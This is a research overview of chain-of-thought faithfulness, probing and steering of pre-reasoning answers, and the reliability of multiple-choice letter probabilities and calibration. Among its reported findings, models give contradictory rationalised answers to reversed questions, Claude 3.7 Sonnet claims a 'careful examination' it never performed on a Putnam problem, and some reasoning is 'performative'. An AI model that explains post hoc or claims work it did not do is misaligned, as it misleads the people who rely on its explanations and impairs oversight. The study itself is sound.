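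When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents and again answered no, this time incorrectly. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times.

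A model might contradict itself by chance, so the researchers sampled ten responses to each question and set three conditions for counting a pair as unfaithful. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across all questions of that type, and the correct answer to the less accurate question had to go against that lean. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates. DeepSeek-R1 was unfaithful on 0.37% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on only two pairs. A base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a rate of 3.25%, against 2.09% for the chat-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, so chat tuning is evidently not the sole cause.

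The change of wording may have led the models to recall different facts rather than to rationalise. For example, they often gave different release dates for the same film when the question was reversed. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs had different facts but the same argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect motivated selection there too, but faulty recall remains a possible explanation. Faulty recall cannot explain the 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, as in Gemini's answers about the river.

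Jeripity Venkata found nearly the reverse pattern, in which models reached opposite answers by similar reasoning. Eight models answered 200 factual questions and saw a document that gave a false answer. Sometimes the document came after the model had answered, and sometimes the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim under one arrangement and rejected it under the other. The two pieces of reasoning in these cases had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

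For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled in two responses that Tsutomu Seki is a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and also taught guitar. In one response it accepted the document's claim that Seki is a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim. Before accepting the claim, it added that another person of the same name might be a politician. This remark supports the answer but barely affects a similarity score based on the whole text. The scores show that most of the reasoning would have suited either answer, but a single sentence could still have decided it.

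### Finding the answer before the first word

All these experiments infer an early answer from what the model writes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it in the activations. They used five small chat-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four tasks with two possible answers:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima using an iPhone
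- whether a statement fits a set of clues about the order of some objects
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so its final colon was the last token before the reasoning. The researchers recorded the model's activations at that colon as a long list of numbers, x, for 500 training questions. They let the model reason and answer, then sorted the lists by the answer it eventually gave. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction:

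w = mean(x when the final answer was "yes") − mean(x when it was "no")

They then measured how closely x aligned with w for each of 500 new questions. If the model did not yet favour any answer at the colon, this score should not predict the model's answer several sentences later.

The AUC measures how good the predictions are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

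| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social judgement | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

These values are slightly inflated because they come from each model's best layer, but most are far above chance. The researchers shuffled which option was A and which was B, and sorted the answers by meaning, so the probe was not merely detecting a tendency to answer "A".

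The results are weakest for logical deduction, the task on which reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. The models apparently worked out much of the answer to deduction problems while writing.

However, a high AUC does not prove that the model had already decided. The activations might encode that an iPhone is out of place at Iwo Jima, which would predict the answer even if the model had not yet reached a conclusion. Cox and colleagues partly accept this. When they translated the direction w back into words, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible", and they argue that such a concept amounts to an answer when it settles the question.

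On the sport task, the probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.956, yet the model changed 52% of a sample of its correct answers when the researchers replaced its reasoning with dots. It seems to have had the relevant information at the outset and still needed the reasoning to use it. This was an exception, as removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

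### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To find out whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The test used questions the model had answered correctly, to see whether steering would make it answer wrongly. Because any large disturbance can confuse a model, the test also added equally long vectors in random directions at right angles to w, for comparison. Steering along w changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task. The random vectors still changed up to about half of the answers, the rate that guessing between two options would produce. The gap was widest in the two largest models, whose answers the random vectors changed less often.

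When the researchers pushed a model towards a chosen answer, it could invent a premise to support that answer, a fault they call confabulation. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without any push, the model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and drew the wrong conclusion from that.

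The other predicted fault is non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. In one problem, a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep. A steered model correctly wrote that the sports car is older than the wagon, then called it plausible that the sports car is the newest of the three.

The researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning. In a random sample of 200 classifications, 47 were confabulation (false premises), 40 were non-entailment (a conclusion that did not follow) and 108 were a mixture of the two. The mixture became more common with stronger steering, so some of these failures probably reflect general damage to the model.

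The timing of the intervention is also a problem. The researchers kept intervening while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than through an early commitment. This could explain the sports car example, where the reasoning stayed sound and only the verdict changed, but not the Messi example, where the intervention had already altered the reasoning. In the Messi example, however, the model may have used the invented premise to reach its answer, which would make the reasoning part of the cause. Cox and colleagues therefore claim only that an answer-relevant direction exists before the reasoning and can influence what follows. They leave open whether they edited a commitment.

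In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether reasoning models would call an external tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering the models reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often justified the reversal in their reasoning.

### Easy and hard questions for larger models

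Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe still predicted the model's answers well on anachronisms but much less well on the other three tasks, and steering had a negligible effect on all four. Developers train such models to reach correct answers through reasoning, which may make the answers depend more on the reasoning.

Larger reasoning models can still settle on answers to easy questions early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that need several steps. The researchers predicted the model's final answer at many points in the reasoning in three ways: training a probe on the activations so far, interrupting the model to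 ask for a letter, and having another model read the text so far and report any answer it indicated.

The second method reads the renormalised letter probability partway through the reasoning. On the recall questions, both this probability and the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before a reader of the text could have. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

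Boppana and colleagues measured the contrast by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps writing as though it were still working out an answer it already has. Not all of the hesitation was performative, since moments of backtracking or sudden realisation occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large shift between answers.

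A probe applied partway through the reasoning can mislead, because the activations just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated this signal from the final answer, using artificial puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. The study read the model's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to be named with 96.6% accuracy. Another probe, trained at the same positions to identify the final answer, was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In the model's conclusion, the second probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer and reached 85.7% one token before it.

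This caution applies less to Cox and colleagues' probe, which they placed before any reasoning, where the next word is seldom an answer. It also did not hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on ordinary exam questions with reasoning switched on, because they could read the final answer far more strongly than the next candidate. Their puzzles are still a good example of the opposite extreme from recall. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them, but its activations before the reasoning predicted the answer no better than chance.

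### A score for each option

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, locates part of a model's pre-reasoning answer in its activations over the list of options. In models from three families, it finds a "correctness direction" at the last few tokens of each option and the punctuation that follows, which encodes the model's estimate of how correct that option is. Raising an option's value along this direction made the models invent reasoning for it. As in the other experiments, such reasoning was less common for multi-step mathematics.

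A score at the end of each option cannot be the whole mechanism, because later tokens cannot influence the activations at earlier ones. Suppose the question is "Which number is larger?" and the options are 40 and 70. At the end of the first option, the model cannot determine whether 40 is correct, because 70 has not appeared yet. If the options come before the question, the model cannot meaningfully score any of them as it reads them. Models can answer both kinds of question, so they must have another way to compare options, though they may still use the scores when available.

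The scores would be a reason to trust letter probabilities. A model could use them to choose a letter, which would then reflect an evaluation of the options' content, even if the explanation that followed was invented.

### When an early answer is a good one

When a model can produce the right answer without written reasoning, deriving it again adds little, so these findings do not necessarily show failures. Cox and colleagues argue that a model that makes a mistake in its reasoning may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake to a wrong conclusion. Tests that plant mistakes in the reasoning would count this as unfaithful, though most users would welcome it. Boppana and colleagues give some evidence that early answers are often good enough. By stopping the reasoning once the probe predicted an answer with high confidence, they cut up to 80% of the text on the recall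 questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

An early answer can still change. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make small edits to a model's correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, the models then changed 52% to 78% of their answers, even though their activations had predicted the answers almost perfectly and removing the reasoning altogether had changed no more than 14%. The models did not need the reasoning to answer, but they often followed it when it was wrong. On social judgements, they changed only 10% to 38% of their answers.

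Asking a model to explain its answer can improve the answer, even when the explanation comes second. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it, and compared this with asking for the answer alone. Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, accuracy rose in 84.62% of the 117 combinations. On a mathematics contest for younger students, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 19.78% to 28.73%.

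The average gain of 15.57% is relative, and the absolute gains were often smaller. On a harder contest, Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.44% to 2.88%, which counts as a gain of 100%. Gemma 3 27B lost two percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and only six of the ten open models improved on a set of simpler arithmetic problems. Sin and colleagues did not set out to compare their method with full reasoning before the answer, so the gains are not a reason to abandon such reasoning.

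The model writes the justification after the answer, so the justification cannot have caused the improvement, and a user could stop the model right after the answer and keep the benefit. Sin and colleagues suggest that the instruction alone puts the model in a better state to answer. They also trained ten models on justifications only, with no training signal from the answers, and accuracy was higher than with plain answering in 91.11% of cases. Preparing to explain an answer may use some of the same computation as working it out. This is a guess, because they did not examine the models' activations, but if it is right, an explanation written afterwards is sometimes less detached from the answer than its position suggests.

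### How much a letter can reveal before the reasoning

Whether a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning depends on the question. In Cox and colleagues' results, Gemma 2 9B was 24.2 percentage points more accurate on logical deduction with reasoning than without it. Each task has only two possible answers, so the answers given with and without reasoning differ whenever only one is right. They must therefore differ on at least 24.2% of the deduction questions and, by the same calculation, at least 0.4% of the anachronism questions. The true figures may be higher, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

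An evaluator who reads the probabilities of the answer letters before the model writes any reasoning can trust them fairly well for questions of recall or recognition, but much less when the answer takes several steps. After the reasoning, the model has almost always named its answer in the text, so the probability of that letter is close to 1 even if the probabilities were spread across several options at the start. Taking both readings would at least show whether the reasoning changed the answer.

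Neither reading depends on the explanation being good. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave models problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the correct answer, n = 1, but it tried only a single case for n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n above 1. It had done no such examination, and in a separate conversation it judged the step invalid.

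## Why letter probabilities and written answers disagree

The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters before any reasoning can reveal an early preference only if the most probable letter matches the answer the model then gives. In chat-tuned models, the two often differ. For example, when asked how much it worried about being the victim of a terrorist attack, one model wrote "Sure! Here's my response: A. Worry a little", but the most probable option letter at the first token was "C", which stood for "Worry a lot".

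### How often they disagree

That example comes from *My Answer is C*, which measured the disagreement question by question in February 2024. The researchers gave six chat-tuned models 414 survey questions about public issues, each in ten different option orders. They also used MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They tried four instructions: select an option, give only a single letter, start with a single letter, or follow an example in which the answer was "C". For each question, they compared the most probable option letter with the choice that a trained classifier found in the written reply. Lyu and colleagues reported a similar problem at about the same time, but looked mainly at overall accuracy.

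On the survey questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Telling a model to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch but did not remove it. On MMLU, with the instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy of letters | Accuracy of written answers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 41.0% | 51.4% |
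| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.2% | 52.0% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 9.0% |

Accuracy scores can hide much of the disagreement. Mixtral's letter and written answer differed on one question in eleven, yet their accuracy scores were within half a point of each other, because the questions where only the letter was right largely cancelled out those where only the written answer was right. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants to rank models, but it should matter to someone who wants to know what a model believes about a particular question.

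### Probability on words that are not options

Suppose a model's probabilities for the first word of its reply are 90% for "Sure", 2% for "A", 1% for "B" and 7% for all other words. Renormalising over the two letters gives A 67%, but that figure is accurate only for the 3% of replies that open with a letter. If 80% of the other replies chose B, the written answer would be B about 79% of the time.

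Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers with limited information would answer it correctly, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as forecasts. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models tended to follow that instruction first. In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A" and about five trillionths in total on the five permitted numbers. When allowed to continue, it wrote "A" and then "50".

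Renormalising turns those five trillionths into a normal-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted whether a reader would answer correctly no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.493. Increasing model size did not fix the problem, since Qwen3-32B typically assigned only 0.4% of its probability to the permitted numbers.

A tiny share of the probability can still carry information. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates how confident a model is in an answer. One of its methods gives the model the question and the answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically received no more than one part in 20 million of the probability, because the Qwen3 models were about to write the label "(A)" or "(B)"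 instead. The raw score had an AUC of 0.473, slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUC to 0.860.

Renormalising therefore recovered a good signal in one case and none in the other, although the options had almost no probability in either. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the total probability on the options. A low total is a useful warning that the model is about to write something else, but an evaluator has to compare the renormalised score with known answers to find out whether it is informative.

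### Option-order bias

Suppose a model assigns answer X a probability of 80% when X is option A and 30% when X is option B. Averaging the two to get 55% corrects for a simple preference for the letter A. But a model that gave X 55% in both orders would have the same average, and its answer would be much closer to a belief in the operational sense. Evaluators who average over orders should therefore also report how much the probability changes between them.

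A precaution that needs less computation is to vary the position of the correct answer from one question to the next. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) rotated the options so that the correct answer fell on each letter equally often. This stops a preference for "A" from inflating the overall score, but each question still appears in only one order, so its letter probabilities keep the bias. Removing the bias from each question takes more computation because the model has to read the question in several orders. There are only two possible orders for two options, but 24 for four. Four rotations are enough to put each of four options under every letter once, which takes four times as much computation as a single reading.

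In 2023 Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, which estimates the preference for each label from a small sample of reordered questions and removes it from the rest. With two options, the idea comes down to

odds of A over B = b × c

where b is the preference for the label A and c is the preference for the content of the option that carries it. In the example, the odds for X are 4 when it is option A and 3/7 when it is option B, so b × c = 4 and c / b = 3/7. Solving these gives c ≈ 1.31, or 57% for X, and b ≈ 3.06. Now suppose the same model gives "A" 75% on a new question, which is odds of 3. Dividing by b leaves roughly even odds, so the apparent preference was almost entirely for the label. The correction needs only one order of the new question, but it assumes that b stays about the same from question to question.

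*Look at the Text*, a follow-up to *My Answer is C* by largely the same researchers, compared PriDe with reading the written answer. It measured bias by how much a model's accuracy varied depending on which of the four letters was correct. In Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, where letters and written answers disagreed more than half the time, the written answers were less biased than the letters, even after correction with PriDe. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 50.8% from written answers and 30.2% from uncorrected letters. The exception was Mistral 7B, where the two disagreed only 10.2% of the time. Its letters were about as good as its written answers, and PriDe improved them further.

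This pattern makes sense because PriDe only redistributes probability among the letters and cannot recover a choice that the model makes several words later. Part of the problem was also that the letter probabilities were read too early, since Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Reading them one or two tokens later made them slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answers.

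Written answers also changed less when the researchers added typos to the question or swapped words around. Mistral was again the exception, partly because it sometimes replied that no option was correct or declined to answer. The letter method cannot record such replies, so it makes the model look more consistent than it is.

### Letters copied from the prompt

A model may copy the answer from an example that was included only to show the desired format. When the example in *My Answer is C* ended with "Answer: C", the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B was "C" on about 85% of the survey questions. With the instruction to start with a single letter, "C" was the most probable letter on 32.1% of them. The model's written answers to the prompt with the example were spread much more evenly across the options, so most of the extra C's did not match the answers it wrote.

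However, when the researchers replaced the "C" in the example with "A/B/C", both the letters and the written answers shifted towards A and B. For factual questions, an evaluator can reduce the problem by giving several examples with different correct letters. Opinion questions have no correct answer to put in an example, so *My Answer is C* advises against using this format for them.

A passing mention of a letter can raise the probability a model assigns to it. Yao and colleagues placed sentences such as "One of the listed options is B" before a question. Such sentences give no reason to choose the named letter, yet they made it more probable in all 13 models tested. This complicates tests of sycophancy, because the user's suggestion usually has to name an option.

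### Refusals

Llama 2 7B refused to answer up to about half of the survey questions in *My Answer is C*. Some letter was still the most probable in each case, so an evaluator who looked only at letters would have recorded an opinion that the model had declined to give. The survey listed "Refused" as an option, but models often wrote a refusal sentence instead of choosing it. Refusals were less common in larger Llama 2 models and explained only part of the mismatch between letter probabilities and written answers.

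Whether to use letter probabilities or written answers depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A user who asks for an opinion and gets a refusal never sees the model's most probable letter, so a study of what users see should count the refusal. For a test of knowledge, the letter may be more informative. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed completely when researchers scored its written answers. The letter probabilities still gave a choice for each question, whereas the written score mostly reflected the model's safety training.

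### Questions with no correct option

Renormalised letter probabilities always add up to 100%, even if every option is wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested how models reply to questions with no correct option. One example was "What is 0 + 0?", with the options 1 and 4 and an instruction to respond solely with A or B. A model passed if it objected or gave the right answer anyway. On simple additions, GPT-4o was right every time when a correct option was available and never passed when there was none.

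Chat tuning often made models more compliant. The pass rate fell from 99% in the base version to 16% in the chat-tuned version for Qwen2-Math-7B, and from 80% to 39% for Qwen2.5-14B. This loss is not inevitable, since DeepSeekMath-7B went from 92% as a base model to 12% after training on example instructions, and then to 100% after reinforcement learning.

Picking "A" here doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats 0 + 0 = 1 as true, because it was explicitly instructed to pick a letter. Changing the wording of that instruction raised Llama 3.1 405B's pass rate from 42.5% to an average of 80.2% across six variants. Góral and colleagues also found that models objected much more often when they could reason before answering.

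In the other cases, the written answer revealed a problem with the letter. Here the two can agree and still both misrepresent how the model would answer if "0" were allowed, so their agreement is not enough to establish a belief.

### Do newer models still disagree?

The models in *My Answer is C* are several generations old, and later ones are better at following a requested format. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) tested eight chat-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Four people read 1,000 replies and recorded the option given as the final answer in each. The researchers then measured how well these judgements agreed with the letter probabilities after the word "Answer:", using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and here has a maximum of 100. Agreement was 94.1 when the prompt required a set format, but only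 74.7 when the models could answer freely.

Yao and colleagues found an even closer match in October 2026. They told models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer with a single letter, and started each reply with "Answer:". The letter the model then wrote was the most probable option letter at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. Models almost never named a letter and then argued against it.

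This is good evidence for letter probabilities in a tightly controlled format, but the test was easy to pass. The software always chose the most probable token, so a mismatch could arise only when that token was not an option letter. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the check does not show that a longer reply would reach the same answer.

For recent models of this size, then, the mismatch depends mainly on how tightly the prompt restricts the reply. But in tests by Molfese and colleagues, requiring a format lowered average accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU from 59.7% to 58.0%, and by 2.5 points on science and mathematics. Most of this evidence comes from small open models.

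Written answers are also an imperfect reference, because a person or a program has to interpret them. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, a language model trained to extract the chosen option from a reply. They gave it 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another. Human readers had treated such replies as having no valid answer, but the better of two versions of xFinder did so for only 1.9% of them. When a reply was ambiguous, xFinder sometimes solved the question itself and reported that answer.

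### The reliability audit

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, examined how much such choices by the evaluator affect the results. Their main comparisons cover five chat-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five question sets and five versions of each prompt, giving 125 combinations, each with 500 questions.

They first compared raw and renormalised letter probabilities. Switching between the two changed the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 0.149 on average. For Mistral 7B, on one prompt about the sentiment of film reviews, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones, so the model's confidence could look nearly useless or very good on the same replies.

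Karmakar and Chatterjee had used one rule to decide which letter a model had predicted and another to decide whether it was right. When they used a single rule for both, the average change fell to 0.114 and the median to 0.017. The average overstates how often the choice matters, because a minority of combinations with very large changes raised it while most changed little.

The audit also found a fault in its own scoring of written answers. When models were asked to reason step by step on ARC, a set of science exam questions, their accuracy appeared to fall to between 10% and 20%, which is worse than guessing. The scoring rule accepted a reply only if it, or its last line, began with the correct letter. A rule that searched the same replies for a letter standing on its own gave 47% to 71%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and making the model choose one letter gave an average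 of 81%. Someone comparing the original scores with letter probabilities would have found a large mismatch and might have blamed the models for it.

The position of the instruction also made a difference. On two short-text classification tasks, all five models did worse, by 6 to 47 percentage points, when the instruction came before the text instead of next to the request for an answer. The two sets of reasoning questions showed no consistent loss. If an evaluator uses one prompt to read letter probabilities and another to collect written answers, some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the exact prompt and scoring rule, and keeping the full replies so that others can score them again.

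### Scoring the options' text

An evaluator can avoid labels by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text. This removes the effect of a preference for the letter "A", but a preference for certain phrases can still affect the result. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured this preference for phrases by scoring the options with and without the question. They checked whether the gap between the two highest-scoring options came mostly from the question or was already there without it.

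When the prompt did not list the options, the models' choices depended more on the options than on the question in about 50% to 60% of cases. With lettered options, the share was about 20% to 40%. The share was similar when the prompt listed the options and the researchers scored their full text, so the improvement seems to come from listing the options rather than from the letters.

Replacing one wrong option with "Hello, everyone." showed how badly text scoring can fail. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama 3.1 8B then picked the greeting 93% of the time. The phrase is short and common, so it has a high probability in almost any context. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, since a longer greeting was then chosen 41% of the time on ARC.

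Cho and colleagues propose scoring each option x by how much the question Q raises its probability, given the other material C about the options:

score(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

An option that is equally probable with and without the question scores zero, however common its wording. With this score, the model chose the greetings less than 0.2% of the time. The method requires a second reading without the question, and it also discards some useful information, because an option can look right on its own by being a true or sensible statement. When Llama 3.1 8B answered lettered questions from MMLU, about 60% of the choices that depended mostly on the options were correct.

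### Starting the reply with a fixed stem

The easiest remedy for missing probability is a fixed stem, a kind of prefill that Cappelletti and colleagues proposed for multiple-choice questions. With their stem, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable token overall was a valid option letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions, up from 9.5%. The stem also raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's letters by an average of 25.9 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. Asking for a letter in the prompt gave smaller and less reliable gains.

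Adding a stem does not always make a model give a valid answer. Phi-4 produced a valid letter on only 41.2% of the MMLU questions even with a stem, and adding one slightly lowered Mistral-Nemo's share of valid letters on a test of social reasoning. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave all valid answers a combined probability below 0.01% after a prefill. Evaluators therefore need to measure the total probability on the options again after adding a stem.

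A high total probability on the permitted answers does not guarantee a good answer either. In the forecasting test by Guo and colleagues, the typical share of probability on the permitted numbers was initially below half in all nine models and under 1% in eight of them. The stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it above half in all nine. For the three Qwen3 models, the average AUC rose from 0.493 to 0.615, so the forecasts now contained some information, but their squared error was still slightly worse than that of predicting 50% every time.

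Even when a stem works perfectly, it answers a different question from the one an evaluator may have in mind. A model left to itself can open its reply in many ways, and the probability that it ends up choosing A is a weighted average over all of them:

p(A | question) = Σ p(opening | question) × p(A | question, opening)

The stem fixes the opening, so the evaluator reads p(A | question, stem), which is one term of the sum without its weight. Suppose a model would write the stem unprompted in 1% of replies and then choose A 95% of the time, but would choose A in only 40% of its other replies. The evaluator would read 95%, while users would see A about 41% of the time. Adding the stem lets the evaluator know where the letter will appear, but the resulting probability doesn't measure how often the model would choose that letter without the stem.

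The gap need not be so large, because the opening sometimes makes little difference. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the chat-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable opening token an average probability of 99.5%. Yet when forced to open with less probable tokens on school mathematics problems, it was right about as often. However, those replies could still include reasoning after the first token, whereas a stem that calls for a letter leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. On questions that take several steps, the lack of reasoning could easily change the answer.

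The only direct way to find out whether letter probabilities match a model's written answers is to let the model answer the same questions freely and compare the results one by one. Cappelletti and colleagues found that letters read after a stem were often about as accurate as free replies, but two methods can be similarly accurate and still disagree on many questions, as they did for Mixtral. The kappa of 74.7 from Molfese and colleagues is more informative because it measures agreement between letters read after "Answer:" and the options that people found in the models' unrestricted replies.

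## What chat training does to the size of a probability

Suppose a model gives one answer letter a probability of 99%, and that letter matches the answer it writes when it can reply freely. As an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, 99% is often about right for a base model but usually too high for a chat-tuned one, partly because reinforcement learning can raise a letter's probability without adding any evidence that the answer is correct.

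### Expected calibration error

A single answer cannot show whether 99% was justified, so evaluators look at many answers at once. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence. In a multiple-choice test, this is normally the probability of the chosen letter. ECE then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

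Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns a probability of 95% to 60 of its answers and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It assigns 60% to the other 40 and gets 24 right, which matches the 60% it assigned. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, all of it from the answers given 95%.

A low ECE does not make the probabilities useful. This model got 72 questions right, so if it had given every answer 72%, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that gives every answer 100% has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, so it will seem better calibrated as it becomes more accurate, even though its confidence never changes. Researchers also draw the bins differently, so ECE figures from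 different papers are only roughly comparable.

### Why next-token training calibrates

During next-token training, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that on a certain kind of two-option question, a model gives its preferred letter 70%, but that letter is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

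Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to its minimum, 0.673. Raising it to 99% would increase the loss to 1.848, because each wrong answer would add much more to the loss. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the frequency of correct answers.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule such as "wherever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simpler adjustment that multiplies every probability above a threshold by the same factor.

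The proof does not establish that real models are calibrated, because training may not find the adjustments that would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. They consider this plausible because developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care about the share of correct labels, and some of their classifiers are severely overconfident.

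### Before and after chat tuning

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering, and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic got a much better result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several collections of multiple-choice questions, listing the options in the prompt and reading the probability of each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included worked examples.

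When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A base model's letter probabilities can therefore be a good guide to which listed option is best without reliably indicating whether any of them is right.

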